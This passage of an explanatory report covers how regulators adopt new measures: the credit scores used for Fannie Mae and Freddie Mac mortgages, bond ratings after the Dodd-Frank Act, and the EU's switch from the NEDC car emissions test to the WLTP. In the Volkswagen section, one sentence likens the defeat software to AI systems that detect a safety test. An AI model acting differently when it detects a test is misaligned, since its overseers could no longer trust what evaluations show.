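| Both high | 68 | $1,118 | $1,400 |
| One high, one low | 64 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Both low | 68 | $2,882 | $2,600 |

Fee income falls to $361,600, but expected losses are still $400,000. The $38,400 shortfall comes from 32 borrowers with mixed scores, whose fees fell from $2,600 to $1,400 each. Half of these borrowers are sound and had been paying too much, so the second score does some good. But Fannie Mae can't tell a mixed loan from one that both scores rate high, although the mixed loan's expected loss is almost 80% larger. If it saw both scores, it could charge $2,000 for the mixed loans and break even again.

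Fannie Mae could instead raise its fees to match the new averages, which are $1,545 for loans delivered with a high score and $2,882 for the rest. A lender that had always used one score would then overpay by about $214 a loan, so it would have a reason to start shopping too.

Several rules limit how much lenders can gain by choosing between scores. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) requires a lender that chooses VantageScore to order it from all three bureaus and use it for every borrower on the loan. Fannie Mae then takes the middle score for each borrower and the lowest of those for the loan. A lender therefore can't combine one spouse's FICO score with the other's VantageScore, or deliver only the highest of the three bureaus' scores. Lenders must still use Classic FICO for loans they underwrite manually.

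A higher score also no longer helps an application through Fannie Mae's automated system. The system dropped its minimum outside credit score in November 2025, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*. Shopping for a higher score can still reduce the price of a loan, but it should not turn a rejection into an approval.

Investors get some protection through disclosure. In August 2026, Fannie Mae (2026) announced that from late October its files for investors who share the default risk could show either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. In September it published past values of the Fannie Score, the internal credit score it has used in underwriting since 2000. Investors can use this measure, which the lender did not choose, to check whether VantageScore loans are riskier than their scores indicate.

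A lender can still compare the two scores and deliver the higher one. The most direct remedy would be to make lenders deliver both scores whenever they have ordered both, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not require this. Using the same fee table for both scores may even have made choosing the higher one more attractive. If the FICO and VantageScore scales still differ as they did in 2017, some borrowers will pay less solely because of that difference.

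### Which new score predicts default better

The 2020 invitation to apply set three measures of accuracy. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic is the largest gap, across all cut-off scores, between the percentage of defaulters and the percentage of other borrowers who score below the cut-off. It runs from 0 for a useless score to 100 for a perfect one. Another measure is how many of the eventual defaulters were in the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers. The Gini coefficient summarises how well the score separates the two groups over its whole range.

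In July 2025, FICO published a study of mortgages opened between April 2016 and April 2017. Its analysts weighted the sample to resemble Fannie Mae's loans and counted borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Classic FICO put 43% of these borrowers in its lowest-scoring tenth, and FICO 10T put 51% there, about 18% more. The K-S statistic, which measures how well a score separates these borrowers from the rest, was 44.3 for Classic FICO and 52.7 for FICO 10T.

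FICO had no VantageScore data to test, so it used a result from the Urban Institute, a research organisation. In the institute's study, the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers included 30% of defaulters under VantageScore 4.0 and 29% under Classic FICO, a relative improvement of 3.4%. FICO concluded that its own new score improved on Classic FICO by five times as much.

That comparison is weak. The Urban Institute used loans from 2013 to 2023 and counted borrowers who had ever fallen 90 days behind. The old score caught 43% of defaulters in one study and 29% in the other, so the two tests were not equivalent. The 3.4% also comes from percentages rounded to whole numbers, so the true improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 7%.

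FICO's paper is more useful for showing a bias that affects all tests of this kind. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally turned away borrowers who scored below 620 on Classic FICO. The loans on record therefore leave out most of the people Classic FICO rated worst, so tests on those loans can't measure how well it identified them. In FICO's original sample, FICO 10T beat Classic FICO by 9.7% on the K-S statistic. After FICO weighted the sample to resemble approved loans, the lead grew to 18.8%.

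FICO used this bias to question whether VantageScore 4.0 was better than Classic FICO at all, but the same bias inflates FICO's own headline figure of 18%. A regulator that tests a new model only on cases that passed the old one will tend to overstate the gain from switching.

Direct comparisons of the two new scores appeared in 2026. *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), which FICO commissioned from Milliman, found FICO 10T ahead on all three measures. FICO says the sample was nearly 20 million mortgages from one credit bureau, covering 2011 to 2023. It puts the score's lead at 2.7% for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans made in 2018 and 8.1% for those made in 2023.

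VantageScore's *Five Fatal Flaws* objected that a test on one bureau's data was meaningless because mortgage lenders use reports from three. A second reply, *Milliman Misleads*, accused Milliman of leaving out the COVID period, when VantageScore says its score did best. It also criticized Milliman's pricing analysis for assuming that the existing FICO fee tables would apply to VantageScore. That objection is much weaker now that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have aligned the fees.

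In July, Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana repeated the test on 46 million mortgages from 2013 to 2025, using the newly published Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac data. FICO paid for this study too, and reports that its score again performed better. The data draw on all three bureaus, which largely resolves VantageScore's first objection. Anyone can download the files and check the result, so the sponsor matters less than it did for the earlier study.

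VantageScore (2026) announced its own comparison in May. It said that version 4.0 was more predictive than both FICO scores but gave no accuracy statistics. It put more emphasis on coverage, saying that VantageScore can score about 33 million more people than FICO 10T, nearly 10 million of them with scores of 620 or above.

VantageScore's website also carries *From Scores to Signals*, a report by the non-profit Prosperity Now that compares VantageScore 4.0 with Classic FICO during the pandemic. Of the Fannie Mae borrowers VantageScore ranked in the top tenth, 0.15% paused their payments and later defaulted, compared with 0.22% of those Classic FICO ranked in the top tenth. The VantageScore rate is 32% lower, a difference of seven borrowers in every 10,000.

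After the repeat study, VantageScore argued that accuracy on past borrowers was the wrong test. Its *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026) calls the statistics arcane and the set of borrowers restricted, and says the real opportunity is to lend to creditworthy people whom other scores miss. It is right about the restriction, because loans already made provide little evidence of how people without a usable FICO score would repay. But for the same reason, the data can't confirm VantageScore's case for lending to them. FICO also says that VantageScore 4.0 gives lower scores to people without a mortgage, which would put first-time buyers at a disadvantage.

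The evidence slightly favours FICO 10T for ranking the borrowers whom Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already serve. If the current timetable holds, FICO 10T will reach the market two years after VantageScore 4.0. That order depended more on when FICO and the two companies agreed on data than on which score performed better.

### When the approved model changes

FICO has also questioned whether lenders are using the same VantageScore 4.0 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested. On August 10, 2022, nearly two years after submitting the score, VantageScore announced that it would stop counting medical debts in collection. FICO argues that these records help predict default, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the published historical scores come from the original formula or the altered one. It warns that if developers can change a model after submitting it, they will make it more lenient to please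 lenders, who pass the risk on to others.

When VantageScore made the change, it said it expected a minimal effect on accuracy for a large segment of the population. The dates also somewhat weaken FICO's charge that the change came after validation. VantageScore announced it ten weeks before FHFA approved the score, so the agency had a chance to take it into account. Still, if the companies had already finished their tests, they approved a formula somewhat different from the one they tested. They could settle the matter by publishing which version they tested and which one produced the historical scores.

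Leaving the formula unchanged would not keep a score entirely stable either. Fannie Mae cautions users of its historical files that credit bureaus have changed how they report several items, including medical collections, tax liens and rent. The same formula can therefore give a borrower a different score today than it would have in 2015 for the same behavior.

VantageScore released version 5.0 of its score in July 2026, when only the 50 lenders in the limited rollout could use version 4.0 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*). FHFA's approval names version 4.0, the first new score it had let into the market in decades, so lenders can't substitute version 5.0. Version 4.0 took more than six and a half years to get from the invitation to apply to general use. At that pace, version 5.0 would reach general use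 in 2033. A second round should go faster, because the rule now exists and the industry's systems can handle more than one score.

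## Credit ratings after the law stopped requiring them

FHFA opened the mortgage market by approving a second credit score. The US Congress took a more drastic step for bonds in 2010, when it told federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings, which they had accepted for 35 years as evidence that a bond was safe. If endorsement alone had kept the largest rating agencies dominant, they should have lost much of their business afterwards.

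A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The investment grades are AAA, the highest, followed by AA, A and BBB. Grades of BB and below are speculative, or "junk". Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue most ratings, and the borrower usually pays for them.

### How a rating came to lower capital requirements

In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to recognise some credit rating agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It needed their ratings for its net capital rule, which sets how much capital brokers must hold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), the SEC started with three agencies and added four more by 2000, but never defined the term or explained how an agency could qualify. Mergers had cut the number back to three by early 2003. A 2006 law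 created a registration procedure, which the SEC began using in 2007.

Other regulators adopted the SEC's list, and *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) describes how firms could meet their capital rules by holding highly rated assets. Capital is the part of a bank's or insurer's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. A high rating could greatly reduce the capital a US bank needed to hold against commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans on offices, shops and other business property. Until the end of 2001, a bank had to hold 8 cents of capital for every dollar of these bonds that was investment grade. From January 2002, it needed only 1.6 cents if the bond was rated AAA or AA and 4 cents if it was rated A, but still 8 cents if it was rated BBB.

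Suppose capital costs a bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money. On $100 million of AA bonds, the new rule frees $6.4 million of capital and saves the bank $320,000 a year. The bank can therefore accept a yield 0.32 percentage points lower, which makes borrowing cheaper for the issuer. An issuer would pay for an AA rating to get this cheaper funding even if every investor already knew exactly how risky the bond was.

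In 1995, Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president of Moody's, warned that once governments regulate by rating, issuers pay for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. The insurer AIG later sold something similar. Its accounts for 2007 show $379 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt goes bad, which it had sold to financial institutions to reduce the capital regulators required them to hold, rather than to reduce their risk. AIG's own high rating made the swaps useful for this purpose.

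### Two tests of the licence argument

The argument is hard to test because a good rating gives investors information and regulatory relief at the same time. Researchers need a case in which only the relief changed.

In February 2003, the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. Investors could already see DBRS's ratings, but now those ratings also counted under the rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields then moved in the direction implied by the DBRS rating. For each notch (one step on the scale, such as from A to A+) by which DBRS rated a firm higher than the other agencies did, the firm's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

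The effect on yields came mainly from firms that DBRS rated higher than its rivals did, as one would expect if investors were paying for permission to hold the bonds more cheaply. If the SEC's decision had also persuaded investors that DBRS was good at its job, yields should have risen for firms that DBRS rated lower, about as much as they fell for the others.

The other test is the 2002 cut in capital requirements for commercial mortgage securities. Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, compared yields on these securities with yields on corporate bonds of the same rating. After the cut, the gap narrowed significantly at AAA and AA, with no comparable change at lower ratings. Rating agencies also upgraded commercial mortgage securities to AA or AAA faster than comparable home-loan securities, whose capital rules had stayed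 the same.

Stanton and Wallace then examined the loss protection behind the ratings, called subordination. In a $100 million pool with 25% subordination, for example, $25 million of junior bonds take the first losses, so the senior bonds lose nothing until losses exceed $25 million. Across 582 deals, the agencies let subordination shrink from 1997 to late 2007, although the loans had changed little. The share of outstanding commercial mortgage securities rated AA or AAA rose from 86% to about 95% in nine years. If the deals made in 2005 had kept the subordination levels of 2000, the senior bonds in most of them would have had no losses.

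The price evidence is more convincing than the evidence on subordination. Subordination had been shrinking for five years before the capital cut took effect, so the cut can't have started the decline. It may have shrunk because the agencies had been too cautious when the market was new, as many people said at the time. *What is subordination about* (An et al.) found that subordination was very weakly related to credit risk, which suggests that bargaining between issuers, agencies and investors also mattered. The capital cut probably raised demand for high ratings in a market where standards were already slipping.

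### How issuers shop among agencies

An issuer can show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one that asks for the least subordination, much as a mortgage lender can now pick the higher of two credit scores. If one agency wants 25% subordination on a $1 billion deal and another accepts 20%, the issuer can choose the second and sell $50 million more of its bonds as AAA, and the stricter agency earns nothing. By early 2007, structured products such as mortgage securities brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, so losing such deals would have been expensive.

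Many economic models of ratings shopping assume that investors don't notice it. Stanton and Wallace doubt this for commercial mortgage securities, because insurers, mutual funds, banks and the government-backed mortgage companies held about 90% of them in 2007. But a bank that knows a rating is generous may still want the bond, because the rating lowers its capital requirement. Regulatory relief can therefore keep ratings shopping profitable even when investors notice it, and recognising more agencies gives issuers more of them to choose from.

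The harm became visible in July 2007, when the agencies began downgrading mortgage securities on an unprecedented scale, cutting some from high investment grade to junk within a short time. Soroushian reports that the downgrades set off fire sales. The licence was one cause of the harm, along with bad loans and mistaken forecasts.

### What federal regulators used instead

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness. They had rewritten most of those rules by 2016. Soroushian sorts the replacements into written definitions, regulators' own formulas and classifications from other third parties.

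Written definitions were the most common replacement for credit ratings. Under a rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, a bond qualifies if the risk of default is low and the bank expects full and timely repayment. The bank makes this judgement itself, but its supervisor can reject it. The bank may still cite a credit rating if it can justify doing so.

The definitions distinguish fewer levels of risk than ratings did. The earlier international capital rules, Basel II, had four risk classes for corporate bonds, but the US version of their successor, Basel III, has one. A bank now needs the same capital for a very safe company's bond as for a riskier company's bond that pays more interest, so it has a reason to buy the riskier one. David Wilson, then the Comptroller's chief national bank examiner, told Congress in 2011 that it was hard to write definitions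 as detailed as the old classes. Banks also gain by being lenient when they judge the bonds they hold.

For mortgage securities and similar products, bank regulators supplied formulas. The main one uses the capital requirement for the underlying loans, the share of loans at least 90 days overdue, and the bond's place in the order of losses. Because it uses overdue payments rather than forecasts, if a town's largest employer closes, the required capital stays the same until local borrowers have missed payments for three months. Bankers can also design securities to do well under a published formula, as they had done with the rating agencies' models. Smaller banks may choose a simpler formula, but each bank has to use the same one for all its securitised holdings, which stops it from choosing the more favourable formula for each security.

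US regulators replaced credit ratings for the debts of foreign governments and banks with country risk classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The agencies' ratings of governments were disputed, but they measured the relevant risk, that a government would default. The OECD warns that its classifications do not measure this risk and should not be compared with those ratings.

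### How insurers' capital fell by four-fifths

Section 939A does not bind state insurance regulators, but they had already started to move away from ratings for mortgage securities. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), hired the asset manager PIMCO in 2009 to model securities backed by home loans. In 2010 it hired BlackRock, another asset manager, to model those backed by commercial mortgages. BlackRock took over both jobs in 2015, so a single vendor had replaced several rating agencies.

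The regulators choose the economic scenarios, and the vendor estimates what each bond will pay under them. It then compares the bond's estimated value with the value on the insurer's books to determine how much capital the insurer needs. An issuer can't shop for a more favorable result, because every bond goes through the same process. But BlackRock also manages investments, and Soroushian suggests that regulators check that it does not use what it learns as a vendor in its investment business.

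In *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, Becker and Opp (2013) found that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, 81% less than the $19.36 billion the old rules would have required. The new system required enough capital to cover expected losses but too little to cover unusually bad ones.

Suppose an insurer has written a $100 bond down to $60, and the bond's expected payout under the model is $65. If that $65 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, $90 and $40, the insurer has an even chance of losing $20. It may have set aside almost nothing for that loss, because the expected payout is higher than the bond's value on its books.

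Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, followed the insurers for longer. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield (riskier) assets in the insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had become less likely to sell old bonds with poor ratings. In the version published in 2022, Becker and colleagues report that insurers kept downgraded mortgage securities much more often than other downgraded assets, and that this tendency was strongest among financially weaker insurers.

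There was a reasonable case for some relief in 2009, when strict requirements might have forced insurers to sell into a collapsing market. But the insurers still held the extra risk in 2015. Regulators could have avoided this problem without keeping ratings, by using the same vendor and scenarios but still requiring capital for bad outcomes. Insurers had little reason to object to a replacement that cut their capital requirements by four-fifths, which may help explain why this switch went much faster than the change of credit scores.

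### The three largest agencies before and after 2010

The three largest agencies kept most of the market. Their share of all outstanding ratings was 98.8% in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to an SEC staff report from January 2025. Other measures show different results.

| What is counted | Share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch |
|---|---|
| All outstanding ratings, 2007 | 98.8% |
| All outstanding ratings, end of 2023 | 94.2% |
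| The same without government securities | 78.6% |
| Asset-backed securities only | 67.2% |
| Revenue of all recognised agencies, 2023 | 91.9% |
| Credit analysts at all recognised agencies | 80.8% |

Government securities make up 77% of all outstanding ratings, largely because states, towns and other public bodies issue so many separate bonds. The three agencies account for almost 99% of ratings in this category, so their share of the total obscures their share of other categories. Counting ratings also gives a small town's bond the same weight as a billion-dollar corporate bond.

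Outstanding ratings also reflect decisions that issuers made years ago. Suppose three agencies hold 99% of ratings, a tenth of all ratings expire each year, and newcomers win 30% of the replacements. After a year, the three would still hold about 96%.

Smaller rating agencies do much more business in some markets than in others. In the first half of 2024, two of them, DBRS and KBRA, rated 46% and 42.5% of new US mortgage-backed securities by value, compared with 14.8% for S&P and 12.9% for Moody's. (The shares add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings.) But KBRA rated less than 1% of new collateralised loan obligations, which are backed by loans to companies, and DBRS rated none.

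Asset-backed securities are also where the three lost the most market share over time. Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012) put their share of outstanding ratings in that category at 91%, and by the end of 2023 it was 67%. Some of this fall is due to reclassification, because DBRS moved many of its ratings from the government category to the asset-backed one in 2023.

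The timing suggests that section 939A contributed little to the overall decline. The three agencies' share of all ratings had already fallen to 96% in the SEC figures reported in 2012, when federal regulators had only begun to issue the new definitions. More than half of the decline since 2007 therefore came before most of the rules changed. The registration procedure that opened in 2007 may have mattered more, because it gave smaller agencies a defined way to gain official recognition, though the financial crisis also damaged the large agencies' reputations in those years.

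### Why the large agencies kept their position

SEC staff list the three largest agencies' long record with investors and their worldwide coverage among the barriers to new entrants. Reputation could partly explain why the three lost the most market share in structured products, where their ratings had failed most visibly, and much less in corporate and government bonds. But issuers may also have moved to smaller agencies because those were more lenient, and market shares can't distinguish between the two motives.

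The rules that still use ratings do little to explain why these three firms dominate. Outside mortgage securities, insurance regulators still base capital requirements on a security's rating if it has one. Insurers increasingly use private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that private ratings rose from 25% of the securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2023 to 42% in 2024. Small and medium-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers used. The remaining rules therefore sustain demand for ratings in general, and smaller agencies meet most of that demand in this market.

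If the licence argument is right, insurers will look for generous agencies here. A 2024 NAIC study reportedly found that small agencies gave private loans better ratings than large ones did, but its publisher withdrew it. According to a news report in an *ESMA public response annex*, KBRA then accused Fitch of misleading the market by relying on the study, and Fitch replied that earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions. Both firms compete for this business, so it remains unclear whether insurers do favour generous agencies.

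Official recognition also still has commercial value. In 2026, Egan-Jones, one of the smallest agencies, was trying to regain the right to rate government and asset-backed debt as a recognised agency, more than a decade after a ban. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC doubted whether the firm had the money and management to rate this debt reliably. Dodd-Frank made recognition more expensive to keep by adding rules on governance and disclosure, and the SEC acknowledged that the cost might deter entrants.

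Private contracts better explain the position of the three large agencies. Pension plans, endowments and mutual funds often have guidelines that tell their managers to buy only bonds rated by specified agencies, and many of these guidelines name S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Some bond indices also name them. An issuer that hires another agency may be unable to sell its bonds to these funds, so it pays for a rating from one of the named agencies. Investors then see those agencies' ratings on nearly every bond and have little reason to rewrite their guidelines. Section 939A applied only to federal rules, so it did not address this network effect.

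Much of the evidence on these contracts comes from KBRA, which would gain if the contracts changed, but the published index rules confirm part of it. The indices have also become more important because index funds, which buy what an index contains, grew from 21% of the assets in US long-term funds at the end of 2011 to 43% at the end of 2021. Even Fitch had to wait until 2017 for J.P. Morgan to count its ratings in the bank's high-yield bond indices.

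## The European car emissions test

The European Union endorsed a car emissions test that every maker had to use, whereas credit scores and bond ratings compete with rivals. A maker can't sell a new model until a national authority has confirmed that it meets EU rules, a step called type approval. For about 25 years, the official carbon dioxide (CO2) value in each approval came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Burning a litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of CO2, so the test also determined a car's official fuel consumption.

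### How the old test worked

The NEDC was a fixed schedule of speeds, which a driver followed with the car's wheels turning on rollers. The urban part, which dates from 1970, lasted 195 seconds and never went above 50 km/h. The driver drove it four times, followed by a 400-second out-of-town part that reached 120 km/h for about ten seconds. The test took 1,180 seconds and covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the test, and at one point it took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h.

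The rules allowed some variation, because no laboratory can repeat a test perfectly. The room could be between 20 and 30°C, and the driver could stray from the set speed by up to 2 km/h. The maker could also declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the measured one, so a car that emitted 125 grams per kilometre (g/km) in the test could be sold as a 120 g/km car. When preparing the car, makers could fully charge the battery so that the engine did not have to recharge it during the test. They could also choose tyres that rolled easily when measuring how much resistance the rollers should apply.

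An approval from one national authority was valid across the EU, so carmakers could choose where to apply. They also paid the laboratories that carried out the tests. Many governments based car taxes and subsidies on the results. From 2009, the EU set each carmaker a target for the average CO2 value of its new cars, with fines that rose to €95 per gram of excess for every car sold. A carmaker that sold a million cars and was over its target could save €95 million by cutting its average by one gram, even if the cut appeared only in the laboratory.

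Changing the test would have changed all these numbers at once. Governments would have had to rewrite their tax bands, and a carmaker could have missed its target even if its cars had stayed the same.

### How the gap widened

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap between cars' official CO2 emissions and their higher emissions on the road, as a percentage of the official value. Its latest report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), used fuel records that German drivers had entered on the website Spritmonitor.de. For petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, the gap rose from 4% for those first registered in 2001 to about 37% for those first registered in 2016.

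Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* gives an earlier ICCT estimate of 42% for the gap, which meant about €400 a year in extra fuel for a typical driver. The earlier estimate is probably higher because it also drew on data from company cars, which typically have a gap about 8 percentage points larger than private cars.

The gap grew faster after the EU adopted its targets. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024) reports that cars built in 2009 had average official CO2 emissions of 146 g/km but emitted 172 g/km on the road, a gap of 18%. The gap grew by just under 2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2009, and by almost 3 points a year from 2009 to 2016. The fleet targets may not be the only cause, because taxes based on CO2 also gave carmakers a reason to seek low test results.

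As a result, the targets achieved less than the official figures implied. Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions fell by 26%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 12%.

### An old cycle, legal tolerances and illegal software

The slow, gentle driving in the NEDC explains why there was a gap but can't by itself explain why it grew, since the cycle stayed the same. New technology accounts for part of the growth. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car stops, saves much more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway. As these systems spread, official values fell faster than fuel use on the road, although makers had broken no rule.

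Makers also learned to game the test legally by using its tolerances more fully. A fully used tolerance adds a fixed amount to the gap, so a growing gap suggests that makers kept finding new tolerances or using more of each. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT pointed out in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that the gap had grown much less in the United States, where regulators had long tested cars already in use. The two markets sell different cars and tax them differently, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits the view that weak checks allowed the gap to grow.

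Illegal defeat devices, which weaken a car's pollution controls outside the test, are a separate problem. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of putting defeat software in its diesel cars. The software detected a laboratory test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure, much as some AI systems can now detect a safety test. The car then ran its full controls on nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the US limit for these gases. The ICCT helped uncover the scandal, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

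The Volkswagen software does not explain the fuel gap. Weaker nitrogen oxide controls on the road probably saved a little fuel, which would have narrowed the gap. The NEDC would still have become a poor guide to fuel use if every carmaker had obeyed the law on defeat devices.

### What replaced it

A United Nations body adopted the new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in March 2014, 18 months before the Volkswagen scandal broke. The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024) describes the test as partly a reaction to the scandal, but the scandal made it harder to postpone a replacement that was already available.

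| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1,180 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Distance | 11 km | 23 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Time standing still | about 24% | about 13% |
| Temperature | 20 to 30°C | 23°C, with an EU correction to 14°C |
| Optional equipment | ignored | counted |

The WLTP also ended the 4% allowance on declared values. The EU required the new test for new car models from September 2017 and for all new cars from September 2018, including models that had already passed the NEDC. Makers could sell some remaining NEDC cars until the end of 2019. The old approvals were therefore grandfathered only briefly, and cars already on the road kept their old values.

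A second new test, the real driving emissions test, dealt with defeat devices. A technician attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in a city, on country roads and on a motorway. Software can't easily recognise the test because it looks like an ordinary journey. The EU applied it to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel. In 2020, the EU cut this to 1.43 times the limit for new models.

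The road test sets no limit for CO2. In 2017 the ICCT called for a similar limit on the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption, but the EU decided to monitor the gap first.

### Converting a target to the new scale

The same car gets a higher CO2 value in the WLTP than in the NEDC. The ICCT's 2024 report uses an average conversion factor of 1.21, so a car rated at 100 g/km in the old test would get about 121 in the new one. Spritmonitor data support that figure. Real-world emissions from cars registered in 2018 were 30% above NEDC values and about 8% above WLTP values, which implies that the WLTP values were about 20% higher than the NEDC values.

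An average factor is good enough for comparing years, but it would have been unfair to makers whose cars gained more or less than 21%. Until 2020, the EU therefore used simulation software to estimate an NEDC value for each car that had taken the WLTP, and it checked makers against their old targets. In 2020, every maker had an average on both scales, and the EU used these to convert its target:

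new target = WLTP average in 2020 × (old target ÷ NEDC average in 2020)

Suppose a carmaker's cars averaged 100 g/km on the old scale and 121 on the new one, and its old target was 95. Its new target is 121 × 95 ÷ 100, or about 115 g/km. The carmaker is about 5% over its target both before and after the conversion.

But this formula rewards a maker for a high WLTP result in 2020. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), warned that makers planned to tune their cars for low NEDC values and high WLTP values during the changeover. If the maker in the example raised its WLTP average to 131, its new target would be about 124. It could then return to its true average of 121 the next year and meet the target without improving any car. T&E calculated that a 10 g/km increase would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025.

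The EU partly closed this loophole. For the targets that apply from 2025 and 2030, it calculated the starting point from laboratory measurements instead of the values makers declared. A maker could no longer gain by declaring a higher value than it had measured, although it might still have prepared the car to emit more during the test.

National governments switched their car taxes to WLTP values at different times. Germany did so for newly registered cars in September 2018, France in March 2020 and the United Kingdom in April 2020. Parallel values let each country change its tax bands when it was ready, but left two official numbers in use for the same car.

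### Fuel meters in every new car

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records their total fuel use and distance travelled. According to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*, manufacturers collect these data wirelessly or when a car is serviced, and inspectors have also collected them at periodic inspections since 2023. The data go to the European Commission, which compares them with the WLTP values. The agency has published data on about 9 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024.

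Díaz and colleagues calculated these gaps from the data up to 2023, weighting them to match the cars sold.

| Type of car | Registered in 2021 | Registered in 2022 | Registered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 17.8% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Diesel | 17.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Petrol plug-in hybrid | 257% | 318% | 387% |
| Diesel plug-in hybrid | 370% | 427% | 736% |

The on-board data show a larger gap for petrol and diesel cars than the 11 to 12% that drivers' reports suggest for the same years. The reports come mostly from private drivers, while companies register around 60% of new cars in Europe. The reports therefore seem to have understated the gap, though they showed a similar trend.

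The first official figures were less reliable than they looked. BusinessLIVE's *Plug-in hybrid cars are 350% thirstier than claimed, European Commission says* (2024) reported a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars registered in 2021, based on data from 600,000 cars of all types. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 17.8% using data from almost 4 million cars from the same year. Some makers had supplied much more of the early data than others. Recent data still have this problem. The combined gap for petrol and diesel cars seems to rise from 18.5% in 2021 to almost 23% in 2023 without weighting, but by only about 1.5 points with it. A regulator that acted on the first data for each year's cars could mistake a change in the sample for a change in the cars.

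### Whether the new test is drifting

The WLTP gap has grown much more slowly than the NEDC gap did. In drivers' reports, it rose from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 12% for those registered in 2023, or 0.8 points a year, and it seems to have levelled off in 2024. The on-board data show a similar rate from 2021 to 2023. The NEDC gap grew by an average of 2.2 points a year from 2001 to 2016.

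The Commission expected some gap because the laboratory can't reproduce every hill, cold morning and traffic jam, or the way each person drives. These conditions explain the size of the gap better than its growth, since hills and winters don't get worse each year. They also don't obviously explain why the average gap over the three years was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. Their buyers may drive differently, but the makers may also differ in how closely they design their cars around the test.

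Even a small drift between official and on-road emissions can hide a lack of progress. From 2018 to 2023, the average official emissions of new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%, while their estimated on-road emissions fell by 1%. Plug-in hybrids caused much of this difference.

### Plug-in hybrids and the postponed correction

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on a petrol or diesel engine. The WLTP measures emissions in both modes and combines the results using a utility factor, the share of driving that the rules assume a car does in battery mode. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km with its engine running. With a utility factor of 85%, its official emissions figure is 15% of 160, or 24 g/km. If its owner rarely charges it and drives only 30% of the distance on the battery, it emits an average of 112 g/km,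 almost five times as much.

The error is in an assumption about how people use the car, so a better laboratory cycle would not fix it. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, compared with 24 g/km in the test. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169 g/km. In one year, the plug-in hybrids' official emissions fell by about 15%, while their emissions on the road rose by 5%.

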